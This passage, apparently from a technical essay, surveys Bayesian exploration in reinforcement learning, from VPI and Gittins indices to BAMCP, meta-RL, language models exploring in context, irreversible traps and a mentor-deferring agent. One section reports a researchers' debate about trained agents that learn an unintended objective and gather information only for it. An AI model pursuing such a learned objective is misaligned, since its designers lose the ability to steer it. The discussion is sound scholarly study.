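In most reinforcement-learning problems, unlike bandit problems, an action's value is a total over many future steps, but after each action the agent sees only one reward and the next state. Dearden and colleagues had the agent assume that each total is normally distributed with an unknown mean and variance, and tried two ways of updating this belief. In moment updating, the agent fills in the unseen part of the total with its current estimate and treats the result almost as if it were an observation. This takes little computation, but the agent soon becomes too sure of its estimates, so VPI shrinks and it stops exploring too early. In mixture updating, the agent averages over the values that the unseen part might have, which is more cautious but requires numerical integration.

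They tested both on three small problems. In the *chain*, the agent can walk to a reward of 10 at the far end or collect 2 at any time by returning to the start, and one move in five goes wrong. In the *loop*, two circular routes give rewards of 1 and 2 per lap, and the agent tends to discover the worse one first. In the *maze*, which has 264 states, the agent should collect three flags before it goes to the goal.

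The other methods included a version of epsilon-greedy called semi-uniform exploration, Boltzmann exploration, and two methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, interval estimation and IEQL+. Interval estimation scores each action by the upper end of a confidence interval, and IEQL+ also passes the bonus back from later states to earlier ones. The researchers tuned every method for each problem. The table gives the total reward for each half of a run, averaged over ten runs. Each half lasted 1,000 steps in the chain and loop, and 20,000 in the maze.

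| Method | Chain | Loop | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-uniform | 1,519, then 1,611 | 186, then 198 | 105, then 161 |
| Boltzmann | 1,606, then 1,623 | 186, then 200 | 195, then 1,024 |
| Interval estimation | 1,523, then 1,543 | 198, then 200 | 246, then 506 |
| IEQL+ | 2,344, then 2,557 | 264, then 293 | 269, then 253 |
| Thompson sampling, mixture updating | 1,210, then 1,307 | 204, then 237 | 128, then 122 |
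| VPI, mixture updating | 1,697, then 2,417 | 326, then 340 | 818, then 1,100 |

VPI did best in the loop and the maze, and IEQL+ did best in the chain. Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of the rule, because those agents update their beliefs in the same way and differ only in how they choose actions. In that comparison, VPI outperformed the other agent on all three problems, by a factor of six or more in the maze.

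The chain scores were still far from the best possible. The method in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) collected 3,003 of a possible 3,677 in its first thousand steps on the very similar chain that Strens used, even in the hardest version, where the agent had the most to learn. VPI also needs more computation than ordinary Q-learning and has more settings to choose. The variance of the initial belief seems to be the most important of these settings.

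The results for the loop show a weakness of the rule. In a thousand steps, a perfect agent would collect 400, and one stuck on the worse route would collect 200. VPI averaged 340 in the second half, with a standard deviation of 92, which is what we would expect if seven runs found the better route and three never did. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can give an action too few tries. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the best policy doesn't cover this rule, because it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. They note that adding random choice would restore the guarantee, but it would also bring back the risk of taking Feared.

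A second paper, *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999), tested the rule in environments where a mistake can lose a lot of reward. The agent has a belief about the environment itself, meaning the probability that each action leads to each state and reward. To find the VPI of an action, the agent draws complete models from this belief, works out the best plan in each, and averages the gains. The agent no longer has to repeat actions many times before it can use information about a distant reward in the states where that information is useful.

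The test environments were mazes with 18 and 56 states. The agent received a reward of 1 for each flag it brought to the goal and −10 for entering one particular square. The paper calls this square a trap, but the damage was not permanent, since the agent could return to it and lose another 10. The baseline was prioritized sweeping, a standard method that learns a single model of the environment and first updates the values likely to change most.

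In the smaller maze, every version of the Bayesian agent except those using very few sampled models collected more reward than the rival. The researchers attribute this to caution. After a few visits, the agent was still unsure about the bad square but had learned it was probably bad, so it stopped going there. In the larger maze, the Bayesian agents explored more widely at first and were better at avoiding the bad square once they had found it.

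The derivation predicts this behavior, since resolving the remaining uncertainty about an action that is almost certainly bad is worth very little. But the agents had no warning about the square and learned to avoid it by receiving the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that VPI limits how often an agent repeats a bad experience. It doesn't test whether an agent with good reason to expect a bad outcome would avoid it the first time. The only evidence for that here is the calculation.

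Estimating VPI from samples also has trouble with rare outcomes. In a test with only 20 models, a number chosen to exaggerate the differences between smoothing methods, two of ten runs without smoothing missed the best strategy. In the larger maze, the most accurate version solved new models from scratch, which took about ten times as much computation as repairing old models after each step.

If the agent in the running example samples 20 models, there is an 82% chance that Feared is good in none of them, and the agent then computes a gain of zero. If Feared is good in one of the 20, the agent estimates the chance that it is good at 5% instead of 1%, and trying it seems worthwhile even if only 213 steps follow. With 500 steps ahead and new models sampled at every step, the agent would more likely than not take Feared within four steps. Sampling therefore brings back some of the risk of Thompson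 sampling, unless the agent uses enough models to represent a 1% chance accurately.

Two later surveys, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), instead criticize VPI mainly for looking only one step ahead.

### The Gittins index

For one class of problems, the classic multi-armed bandits, each action can be given a score that takes all later learning into account, and choosing the action with the highest score is provably optimal. This score is called the *Gittins index*, after the statistician John Gittins. The mathematician Peter Whittle recalled a well-known colleague who replied that the bandit problem "is not of such a nature that it *can* be solved" when told that someone had solved it.

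*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the index as a comparison between each uncertain option and an equivalent certain one. Suppose an agent's only alternative to an uncertain action is a fixed, certain reward, which it can switch to whenever it likes. The agent should take the reward at once if it is high, but try the action first if it is low. The action's index is the certain reward at which the two choices are equally good.

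Their simplest example has two closed boxes, each of which costs 1 to open, and an open box that holds 10. The agent may open as many boxes as it wants but can keep the contents of only one. The first closed box holds 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Its index is 12, because an agent that already had 12 would have a one-half chance of gaining 2, so its expected gain would equal the cost of opening the box. The second holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing, so its index is 13. The best plan is to start with the second box, although the first has a higher average value and would be the better choice if the agent could open only one.

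*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a formula for bandits that covers the case where one try reveals everything about an action. A safe action always gives a reward of *F*, between 0 and 1. A risky action is good with probability ψ, and it always gives 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Trying the risky action once instead of the safe one lowers the expected reward on that step by *F* − ψ. If the risky action is good, the agent can then earn 1 − *F* more on every later step, so the expected gain per later step is ψ(1 − *F*).

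With a discount factor γ, a gain of 1 on every later step is worth γ/(1 − γ) now. The index ν is the safe payment at which cost and gain are equal:

$$\nu - \psi = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\psi(1-\nu) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nu = \frac{\psi}{1-\gamma+\gamma\psi}$$

For example, suppose the risky action has a 30% chance of being good and γ is 0.9. The index is 0.3/0.37, or 0.81, so the agent should try the risky action unless the safe one gives a reward above 0.81. If the safe reward is 0.6, trying the risky action once gives up 0.3 in expected reward but adds an expected 0.12 to each later step, which totals 1.08 after discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt identify the difference between the index and the risky action's expected reward, here 0.51, as the value of information. The difference is zero when γ is zero, and the index approaches the best possible reward as γ approaches 1.

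Feared fits the formula after a change of scale that turns −1,000 into 0 and 100 into 1. Safe then pays 1,010/1,100, or 0.918, and ψ is 0.01. The index reaches 0.918 when γ is about 0.9991. At that discount factor γ/(1 − γ) is 1,110, so the threshold is the same as before. The same reasoning gives an index for Mild. In the original units, the indices are:

| Discount factor | Equivalent later steps | Safe | Mild | Feared |
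|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | −989 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 9.4 | −978 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 12.5 | −899 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 10 | 16.6 | −447 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 10 | 20.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9995 | 1,999 | 10 | 21.2 | 48 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.999, the agent tries Mild and never Feared. At 0.9995 it tries Feared first, because Feared's small chance of yielding a reward of 100 on every step now outweighs everything else. Tannira and Bettencourt remark that designers of reinforcement-learning agents choose the discount factor mostly for computational convenience. That choice can also determine how much danger the agent accepts. Here, raising the factor from 0.999 to 0.9995 makes the agent accept a 99% chance of losing 1,000.

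Scully and Terenin prove that a policy is Bayes-optimal if and only if it always takes an action with the highest index. The theorem requires that taking one action neither changes the others nor reveals anything about them. It also requires either bounded rewards with a discount factor below 1, or a process that is sure to end. Under these conditions, the agent can compute each action's index separately.

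The theorem holds only under narrow conditions, and Scully and Terenin describe it as fragile. It doesn't cover the action whose reward reveals which of the others is best, because that action's index leaves out what the agent would learn about the others. The theorem also fails when all the actions share a deadline, since time runs out for every action whichever one the agent takes. Even where the theorem holds, an index can be hard to compute if the possible beliefs form a continuum. Scully and Terenin show that indices often remain a good guide outside the theorem's conditions, for instance in Bayesian optimization, where the agent learns about neighboring options from the one it tries. But when actions also change the situation the agent faces next, the agent has to compare whole plans, including what it would learn along the way and how it would respond.

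## Planning over what the agent may come to believe

In 1959, Bellman and Kalaba described a way to choose actions that takes all later learning into account in any problem, not only bandits. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, therefore consider the choice between exploring and exploiting already solved in principle, provided the agent has a prior. The agent plans over *hyperstates*, which are pairs of a state and a belief, much as a chess program plans over the positions the board may reach. The agent doesn't know which results it will see, but its current belief gives a probability for each, and Bayes' rule gives the belief it would hold afterwards.

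Write *V*ₙ(*s*, *b*) for the highest total reward the agent can expect from *n* more steps if it is in state *s* and holds belief *b*. With no steps left, this is zero. Otherwise

$$V_n(s,b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, V_{n-1}(s', b') \mid s, b, a \,\right]$$

where *r* is the reward from action *a*, *s*′ is the next state and *b*′ is the updated belief. The agent takes the action that achieves the maximum. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* uses an equation of this form to define Bayes-optimal behavior.

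The combined score is the action value, computed with the belief included, so the equation contains no bonus and no exchange rate. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) point out in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* that reducing uncertainty has value here only through the reward it is likely to bring later.

The equation also covers losses that cannot be undone. In the irreversible version of the running example, trying Feared with *n* later steps is worth −989 + *n*, because the agent has a 1% chance of collecting 100 on every later step and otherwise collects nothing on them. Always taking Safe is worth 10 + 10*n*. The agent therefore never tries Feared, however long the horizon, whereas in the reversible version it tries Feared when more than 1,110 later steps remain.

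### Three pulls, worked by hand

In *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) apply this method to slot machines that pay either 1 or 0. Suppose the agent initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *w* successes in *n* pulls of a machine, it estimates that the next pull will succeed with probability (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Suppose the agent has one such machine, three pulls left, and an alternative that pays 0.58 every time. It works backwards from the last pull. In the table, each option's value is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that option next and chooses well afterwards.

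| Results so far | Pulls left | Chance of success | Value of the machine | Value of the sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| One success, one failure | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Two failures | 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| One success | 2 | 2/3 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| One failure | 2 | 1/3 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| None | 3 | 1/2 | 1.76 | 1.74 |

After one success, for example, the next pull pays 2/3 on average. If it succeeds, the agent uses the machine again and expects 0.75. If it fails, the agent switches and collects 0.58. The expected total for these two pulls is 2/3 + (2/3 × 0.75) + (1/3 × 0.58), or 1.36. Starting with the machine is worth 0.5 + (1/2 × 1.36) + (1/2 × 1.16), or 1.76.

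So the agent should start with the machine, although the sure payment is higher than what it expects from the first pull. If it had only two pulls, the machine would be worth 1.12 and the sure payment 1.16, so the agent should not try the machine at all.

Every number in the table is an expected total reward. We could later split the 1.76 into 0.50 from the first pull, 1.16 from two sure payments and 0.10 for the information from the first pull, but the agent never needs this split. We also can't sort its moves into exploration and exploitation. When it pulls the machine again after a success, that option has the highest expected reward on that step and also gives the agent more information.

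### When one observation is worth nothing

Suppose the sure payment is 0.7 instead. After one pull, the agent expects the machine to succeed either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and it would go back to the sure payment in both cases. The value of information from a single pull is therefore zero, however many steps remain. But two successes would raise the estimate to 3/4, and the agent would then choose the machine.

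Even a crude plan takes advantage of this over a hundred steps. The agent pulls the machine once, pulls again if the first pull succeeds, and keeps pulling only if both succeed, which happens a third of the time. This plan yields 71.4 on average, compared with 70 from always taking the sure payment. The exact calculation shows that the agent should try the machine whenever at least 11 steps remain, including the current one.

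The VPI rule errs in the other direction because it overstates what one pull reveals. It would have the agent try the machine with only six steps left, which is too few to make up the expected loss.

Analysts have long used the one-observation calculation because the exact one takes too much computation. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call this normal practice in decision analysis and in expert systems, where a program chooses the next test as if it were the last. They propose evaluating long series of tests together, using the statistical regularities of large samples.

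The error is most likely when each observation is noisy. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) compares drawing a conclusion from one success or failure to judging a baseball hitter after one turn at bat. In such cases, the value of repeating an experiment can follow an S-shaped curve, in which the first few repetitions add almost nothing and the next ones add a lot.

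This also undermines the usual argument for choosing observations one at a time. If each new observation were worth less than the ones before, always picking the most valuable next one would achieve at least 63% of the best possible value. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows that value of information doesn't have this property, because it may take several observations to justify a different action. One odd consequence is that an experimenter with many identical options and a limited budget often does better to ignore some of them than to test them all equally (Frazier and Powell, *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*).

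The problem depends partly on the form the information takes. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) proves that even a very small quantity of information has some value if the decision-maker can choose the most useful form for it. But an agent at a slot machine can't choose a more useful kind of result.

### The cost of looking ahead

Duff and Barto give the example of dividing twenty flips between two biased coins to get as many heads as possible. The agent can flip either coin and see heads or tails, so each flip has four possible outcomes, and there are 4^20, or about a trillion, possible histories. Only the counts of heads and tails for each coin matter, so a computer can merge histories with the same counts, which leaves 10,626 beliefs. With ten coins, merging would still leave about 138 billion.

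Merging helps less when rewards can take many values or when the belief has no short summary. In general, the computation grows exponentially with the horizon, a difficulty Bellman called the "problem of the expanding grid". Wang and colleagues add that no efficient method can guarantee even a good approximation in every case.

Exact solutions are still useful in small problems for checking methods that need less computation. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) studies bandits whose rewards drift over time. For problems with two actions, it computes the best policy exactly and compares it with an approximate formula, which did equally well within the margin of error in all six cases tested.

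In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Vanessa Kosoy says researchers use posterior sampling instead of the Bayes-optimal policy because it takes less computation. If the agent considers a finite list of small environments possible, it can run posterior sampling in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Kosoy believes no such method exists for the Bayes-optimal policy, but isn't completely sure of the proof. An agent that uses posterior sampling therefore takes a 1% risk with Feared on every step partly to save computation.

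### Searching a small part of the tree

An agent can also look ahead along only some of the possible futures. In Wang and colleagues' method, the agent builds a tree of imagined actions and results until the tree has a fixed number of nodes. It uses Thompson sampling to decide which branches to extend, so it doesn't waste effort on actions that are almost certainly poor. Where a branch stops, the agent multiplies the best expected reward under its updated belief by the number of steps left. It then works backwards as in the table above. The random choices happen only inside the simulation, so the agent may imagine taking Feared without actually taking it.

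Even a shallow tree can partly correct the error in one-step value of information. With a sure payment of 0.7, an agent that considers only one pull never tries the machine. An agent that looks two pulls ahead tries it when at least 16 steps remain, though the ideal threshold is 11.

Wang and colleagues looked one or two steps ahead in problems of up to twenty steps. On bandits with five actions, both their method and an ordinary balanced tree collected more reward than all the one-step rules, including VPI with a similar amount of computation. Their way of growing the tree made little difference on these bandits, but it had a clear advantage when the agent could choose from a continuous range of actions and the result of one action gave information about nearby ones. All of these problems were small, and planning in them was easy once the agent had a model.

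Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, went further with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind strong Go programs. Before each real action, their algorithm, BAMCP, repeats these steps many times:

1. It draws one complete model of the environment from the agent's current belief.
2. It simulates a run in that model. Within the tree built so far, it picks actions by average simulated reward plus a UCB-style bonus.
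3. When it reaches a new part of the tree, it adds a node and finishes the run with a simple policy.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average for every action along the way.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. BAMCP's main saving in computation is that it never updates the belief during a simulation. The tree still accounts for learning, because the outcomes determine which simulations reach each branch. In the slot-machine example, models with high success rates produce more first-pull successes, so the average success rate among simulations that reach the branch "one success" is 2/3, the same value Bayes' rule gives. Guez and colleagues prove that with enough simulations, and a suitable weight on the bonus, the algorithm converges on the Bayes-optimal choice.

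They tested it on the loop and maze that Dearden and colleagues had used for VPI. In the loop, BAMCP collected a total reward of 388 in 1,000 steps, compared with 326 for VPI and 377 for the posterior sampling method of Strens. In the maze, it collected 965 in 20,000 steps, compared with 818 for VPI. Part of the improvement over VPI probably comes from BAMCP planning with a model of the environment and, in the maze, starting from a prior suited to it. A fairer comparison is with a method that also plans with a model but adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. That method collected 386 in the loop but only 185 in the maze, even though the researchers tuned its bonus for each problem and did not need to tune BAMCP.

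BAMCP can be slow when two actions are almost equally good. In one test, the better action was worth 10.088 and the other 10.084, and the algorithm often chose the wrong one, though this mistake loses almost nothing. More seriously, the search can neglect a good plan for a long time if the plan starts in a part of the tree where most rewards are low. An action like Feared also needs many simulations before its average is reliable, as with VPI estimated from samples. BAMCP's performance also depends on its prior. On an infinite grid with rewards clustered by row and column, the agent collected less reward when the researchers swapped the assumptions about rows and columns.

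### Agents that learn how to explore

A designer can train a neural network to behave as if it had planned, instead of having it plan at every step. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent with a memory trains on many different environments. It acts in each one for a whole run, often several episodes long, and can adapt during the run only through what it remembers. Training then adjusts the network to raise the total reward of such runs. The collection of environments acts as the prior, and the agent's memory replaces an explicit belief. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) judges these methods against the Bayes-optimal policy, since no policy can get more reward on average over the collection. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent may get less reward at first than one that already knows its environment, because it has to find out which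 environment it is in.

Even with the right objective, training may not find the right policy. Norman and Clune found in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (NeurIPS 2024) that leading methods fail when exploration requires giving up early reward. An untrained agent can't yet use what it discovers, so exploring only lowers its total reward, and training teaches it to stop. It then never finds anything worth using, so it never learns to use discoveries.

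In their simplest test, one action always gave a reward of 0.5, and the others had unknown average rewards centered on 0. The best plan over a hundred pulls is to look for an action that averages well above 0.5 and then repeat it. Thompson sampling collected an average total of 123. RL², an established method, averaged 56 because four of its five training runs produced an agent that took only the sure action and collected exactly 50. When the researchers lowered the sure reward to 0, RL² learned to explore and collected much more, although that version of the problem offers less reward.

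Norman and Clune's solution, First-Explore, trains two policies. One tries to maximize reward in the current episode, using what the agent has seen. The other explores, and is rewarded in training only for improving the first policy's later results. The designer then tests how many exploratory episodes give the highest total reward. First-Explore averaged 128 on the bandit problem. In a simulated maze where most of the prizes were penalties, it averaged 0.47 out of a possible 0.64, while none of the three rival methods averaged more than 0.07.

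Separating the two policies also removes losses from the exploring policy's score. Norman and Clune warn that such a policy could be unsafe outside a simulator, and give the example of a robot chef that tries dangerous mistakes in a real kitchen despite the penalties. In the running example, the exploring policy would try Feared after learning Mild's reward, because it would have nothing else left to learn. Choosing the number of exploratory steps by total reward would stop it after Mild, but only because it happened to try Mild first. Norman and Clune suggest adding a safety penalty to the exploring policy's training, but someone would have to decide how large to make it.

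### Language models that explore in context

A language model can also learn from results in its prompt, without changing its weights. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to make up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection and started again from the same position. Their method, LaMer, gives early attempts credit for success in later ones, while the best ordinary training method they tested treats every attempt as independent. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on its first attempt and within three attempts.

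| Task | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | 41.6, then 44.1 | 42.4, then 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0, then 55.1 | 44.1, then 74.4 |
| Webshop, a simulated online store | 73.4, then 75.2 | 67.8, then 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the model trained with LaMer did worse on its first attempt and much better by the third, as expected of an agent that gives up some early reward to learn. The amount of exploration depended on a discount factor between attempts. A value of 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 for MineSweeper. Training took about twice as long, because the model had to make its attempts in sequence. A failed attempt never did lasting harm in these tasks, so the results don't show whether the model would explore cautiously where failure could do such harm.

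Without such training, a model's exploration can depend heavily on wording. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice between three actions that always paid 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the actions' names. They measured regret from 0 (always taking the best action) to 1 (always taking the worst). UCB1, which ignores names, scored 0.15, and Qwen3-32B scored about the same when the names were random strings. When the worst action was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task. OLMo-3.1-32B's regret reached 1.00 in one case. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less sensitive to names, but its regret reached 0.56 when the misleading names relied on knowledge of clothing.

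The names act like a strong prior. Accurate names reduced regret almost to zero, so trusting them is reasonable if names are usually accurate. The failure is that a model with many steps left didn't use even one to check the names. A warning that names might mislead usually lowered regret when they did mislead and raised it when they didn't.

The models also explored more after negative rewards than after positive ones, even when the differences between the actions were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models expect rewards on a certain scale. A Bayes-optimal agent that believed most rewards were positive would also try other actions after a negative one. But the models' expectation comes from patterns in the training text, and nobody chose it for the task. The experiments used only ten runs per condition and fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest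 models.

### Who weighs the value of information

The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah have debated whether the agent or its designers should be regarded as making these trade-offs. Hubinger started with the shift from explicit exploration rules, such as epsilon-greedy, to exploration that a policy learns through training. Ideally, Hubinger argued, an agent would explore because it judged the information useful for its objective. But a trained agent may have learned an objective its designers didn't intend, and it would then value information only for that objective. For example, an agent might learn to look for a green arrow when its designers wanted it to reach the end of the maze. It might search a larger maze very well, but it would have no reason to test which goal was right.

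Shah replied that this argument mixed two kinds of exploration. A training algorithm explores across episodes when it collects varied runs to find out where the reward is. Epsilon-greedy, Boltzmann exploration, entropy terms and novelty bonuses are all methods of this kind. They work because people designed them with the value of information in mind, and the agent itself doesn't weigh that value. A trained policy explores within an episode when it finds out which environment it is in and adapts. Shah's example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Its designers varied the strength of a monster in training, so it learned to check how strong the monster was in each game.

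Hubinger accepted the distinction, but noted that it is less clear when an agent keeps learning while in use. Hubinger and Shah still disagreed about how exploration across episodes would arise. Hubinger expected an agent with a fixed objective to explore so that training would make it better at pursuing that objective. Shah saw no reason why ordinary deep reinforcement learning would produce this behavior, since it rewards a policy only for what happens within an episode.

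They also differed on how much restraint an agent needs. Shah argued that an agent with the right uncertainty about its objective would also explore what that objective is, by calculating the value of information, and would need extra limits only if it couldn't calculate this properly. Hubinger replied that it was unclear what the right uncertainty would be, how to build such an agent, or how to check that the attempt had succeeded. The exact solution supports Shah's argument when the agent has a sound prior over both its environment and its objective, but it doesn't answer Hubinger's question of where that prior would come from.

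Methods such as LaMer move some exploration from the training algorithm into the policy itself. Training rewards the model for success over three attempts, so the policy learns to explore between attempts. But the training algorithm still explores in the older way, by sampling many varied attempts and reinforcing the better ones. An agent trained like this on the running example could learn never to take Feared, but it would probably have taken Feared many times during training.

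## Disasters that cannot be undone and the option of asking a mentor

Designers can accept such losses in training because they can restart the simulator. The irreversible version of the running example has no restart, and a Bayes-optimal agent never tries Feared there, however long it runs.

This is because a bad result also means losing the 10 that Safe would have given on every later step. Each later step adds only 0.9 to the expected gain from trying Feared but 9.9 to the expected loss (a 99% chance of missing 10).

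Only a better chance of a good result could make the try worthwhile. Call this chance *p*, and suppose *N* steps remain, including the current one. Trying Feared yields 100*N* with probability *p* and −1,000 otherwise, while Safe yields 10*N*. The agent should try Feared if

$$p > \frac{N + 100}{10N + 100}$$

The table compares this with the reversible version, where the agent can go back to Safe after a bad result.

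| Steps remaining | Chance needed, reversible | Chance needed, irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 55% |
| 100 | 10.1% | 18.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 10.1% |

If the agent can recover from a bad result, even a tiny chance of a good one justifies trying Feared when the run is long enough. But if it can't recover, the chance must be above 10% however long the run, the ratio of what Safe yields to the most Feared can yield. Over a long run, the immediate loss of 1,000 matters little compared with the future utility the agent is risking. If the agent had already found that Mild yields 15, the threshold would be 15%, so an agent that is doing well has more reason to avoid irreversible risks.

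### Why most of the theory leaves traps out

Most theoretical guarantees for exploring agents exclude disasters that cannot be undone. They assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. It can then recover from every mistake, so it can explore simply by going wherever it has rarely been. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) argues that most physical systems don't satisfy this assumption and would break before the agent had explored much.

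*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small environments to show that theorists need some such assumption. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 on every step, and action *b* leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions swap roles. An agent that can't tell the environments apart has at least a one-half chance of entering the trap in one of them, and its expected regret there grows in proportion to the length of the run.

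Another way around the problem is to divide the run into episodes. Either the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, or the measure of regret takes the agent's earlier mistakes as given. By that measure, an agent in a trap has no further regret, because no other action there would be better. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret of this kind in a sufficiently general class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

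An agent can choose between *a* and *b* if it believes one of the two environments is more likely. If it is 99% sure that *b* leads to the trap, it takes *a* and does badly only in the unlikely case. But it then has no guarantee of doing well in both environments, and most of the theory is about guarantees that hold whichever environment the agent is in.

### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that meeting even a fairly modest guarantee of this sort can doom an agent. They consider all *computable* environments, those whose probabilities a computer can calculate. These environments never restart, may contain traps, and give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from the agent's current position, scaled to lie between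 0 and 1.

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero, so it can keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Both definitions measure value from the agent's current situation, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal.

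The theorem also assumes that there is no heaven, meaning that no course of action in the true environment makes the value approach 1. A value near 1 would mean near-maximal reward almost all the time from then on. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often under this assumption.

The main step is the "Try Everything" lemma. Take any plan that a computer could carry out, and any situation that a program could recognize and that keeps recurring. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out the plan from that situation infinitely often, for any chosen number of steps. The proof is by contradiction:

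1. Suppose that the agent carries out the plan only *n* times.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent carries out the plan once more, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. This environment is also computable. Since the agent never makes the extra attempt, it has the same experiences in both.
4. In the second environment, the agent could obtain a value of 1 whenever the situation recurs, by carrying out the plan. Its actual value stays below 1, because there is no heaven in the true environment. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

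The proof extends the argument to plans of several steps, one step at a time. The agent must keep trying even after disappointing results, because the next attempt could always lead to heaven.

Suppose a plan has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it from a certain recurring situation. The agent's chance of surviving *k* attempts is at most (1 − ε)^*k*, which falls to zero as *k* grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about one in 22,000. The agent can escape destruction only if such opportunities stop arising. Every event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, and the agent ends up either destroyed or permanently unable to destroy itself.

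Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They point out that mental hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use for self-destruction, so an advanced agent with no such opportunity must have lost much of its power to act. They don't apply the word to a chess program, which never had this power. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, since opportunities for destruction may keep arising as long as they don't make up a steady share of the agent's time.

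This generalizes Appel's objection to exploration steps, because it covers every method with such a guarantee, whatever makes the agent explore. These methods include a form of Thompson sampling in which the agent keeps each hypothesis for longer and longer periods, as well as BayesExp and Inq, which explore to gain information. Epsilon-greedy exploration can expose the agent to the risks of exploring forever without providing the guarantee, because it isn't thorough enough. For example, if ε is 1/*t* at step *t*, the agent may never discover something that can be observed only at exponentially rarer moments.

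The theorem sets no limit on how long disaster may take to arrive, so an agent could do well for a very long time first. It also assumes that the agent must succeed in every computable environment, including absurd ones. As a child, one of its authors wondered whether a person could fly by jumping from high enough. The author thought this unlikely and never tried it, but was bothered by the thought of missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep testing the idea by jumping.

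### Why not rely on the agent's own belief?

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and may stop exploring when it judges that exploring is no longer worth the risk. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, asked Cohen why the paper called for more theory about "parenting" artificial agents instead of recommending Bayes-optimality.

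Cohen replied that parenting and Bayes-optimality are compatible, since the simplest kind of parenting would help an agent that is already Bayes-optimal. How much a Bayes-optimal agent explores or learns depends on its prior, and almost any behavior is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Cohen agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning against safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no assurance that it would find the right balance.

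The running example supports both of them. In the irreversible version, a Bayes-optimal agent that gives Feared a 1% chance of being good never tries it. If its prior were 20%, it would try Feared at the start of a hundred-step run, despite estimating an 80% chance that doing so would end the run immediately. Both choices are correct given the agent's prior, so its safety depends on where that prior came from.

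Rohin Shah, also commenting on the theorem, argued that some exploration can still be safe. Someone with a good model of the world may not know whether an unfamiliar food will taste good, but can be confident before trying it that it isn't poisonous. Mild is an action of this kind. To learn whether an action like Feared is dangerous, an agent needs a source of information other than trying it.

### Mentee, an agent that lets someone else explore

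Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee has beliefs about its environment and about how its mentor behaves. On each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or defers to the mentor, who chooses the action instead. It then sees the choice and the result, and updates its beliefs.

Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. For each number of steps *m*, it calculates the information *I*ₘ it would gain about the environment and the mentor if the mentor chose the next *m* actions. The probability of deferring is then approximately

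$$\beta \approx \sum_{m} \frac{1}{m(m+1)}\,\min\left(1,\; \frac{\eta\, I_m}{m}\right)$$

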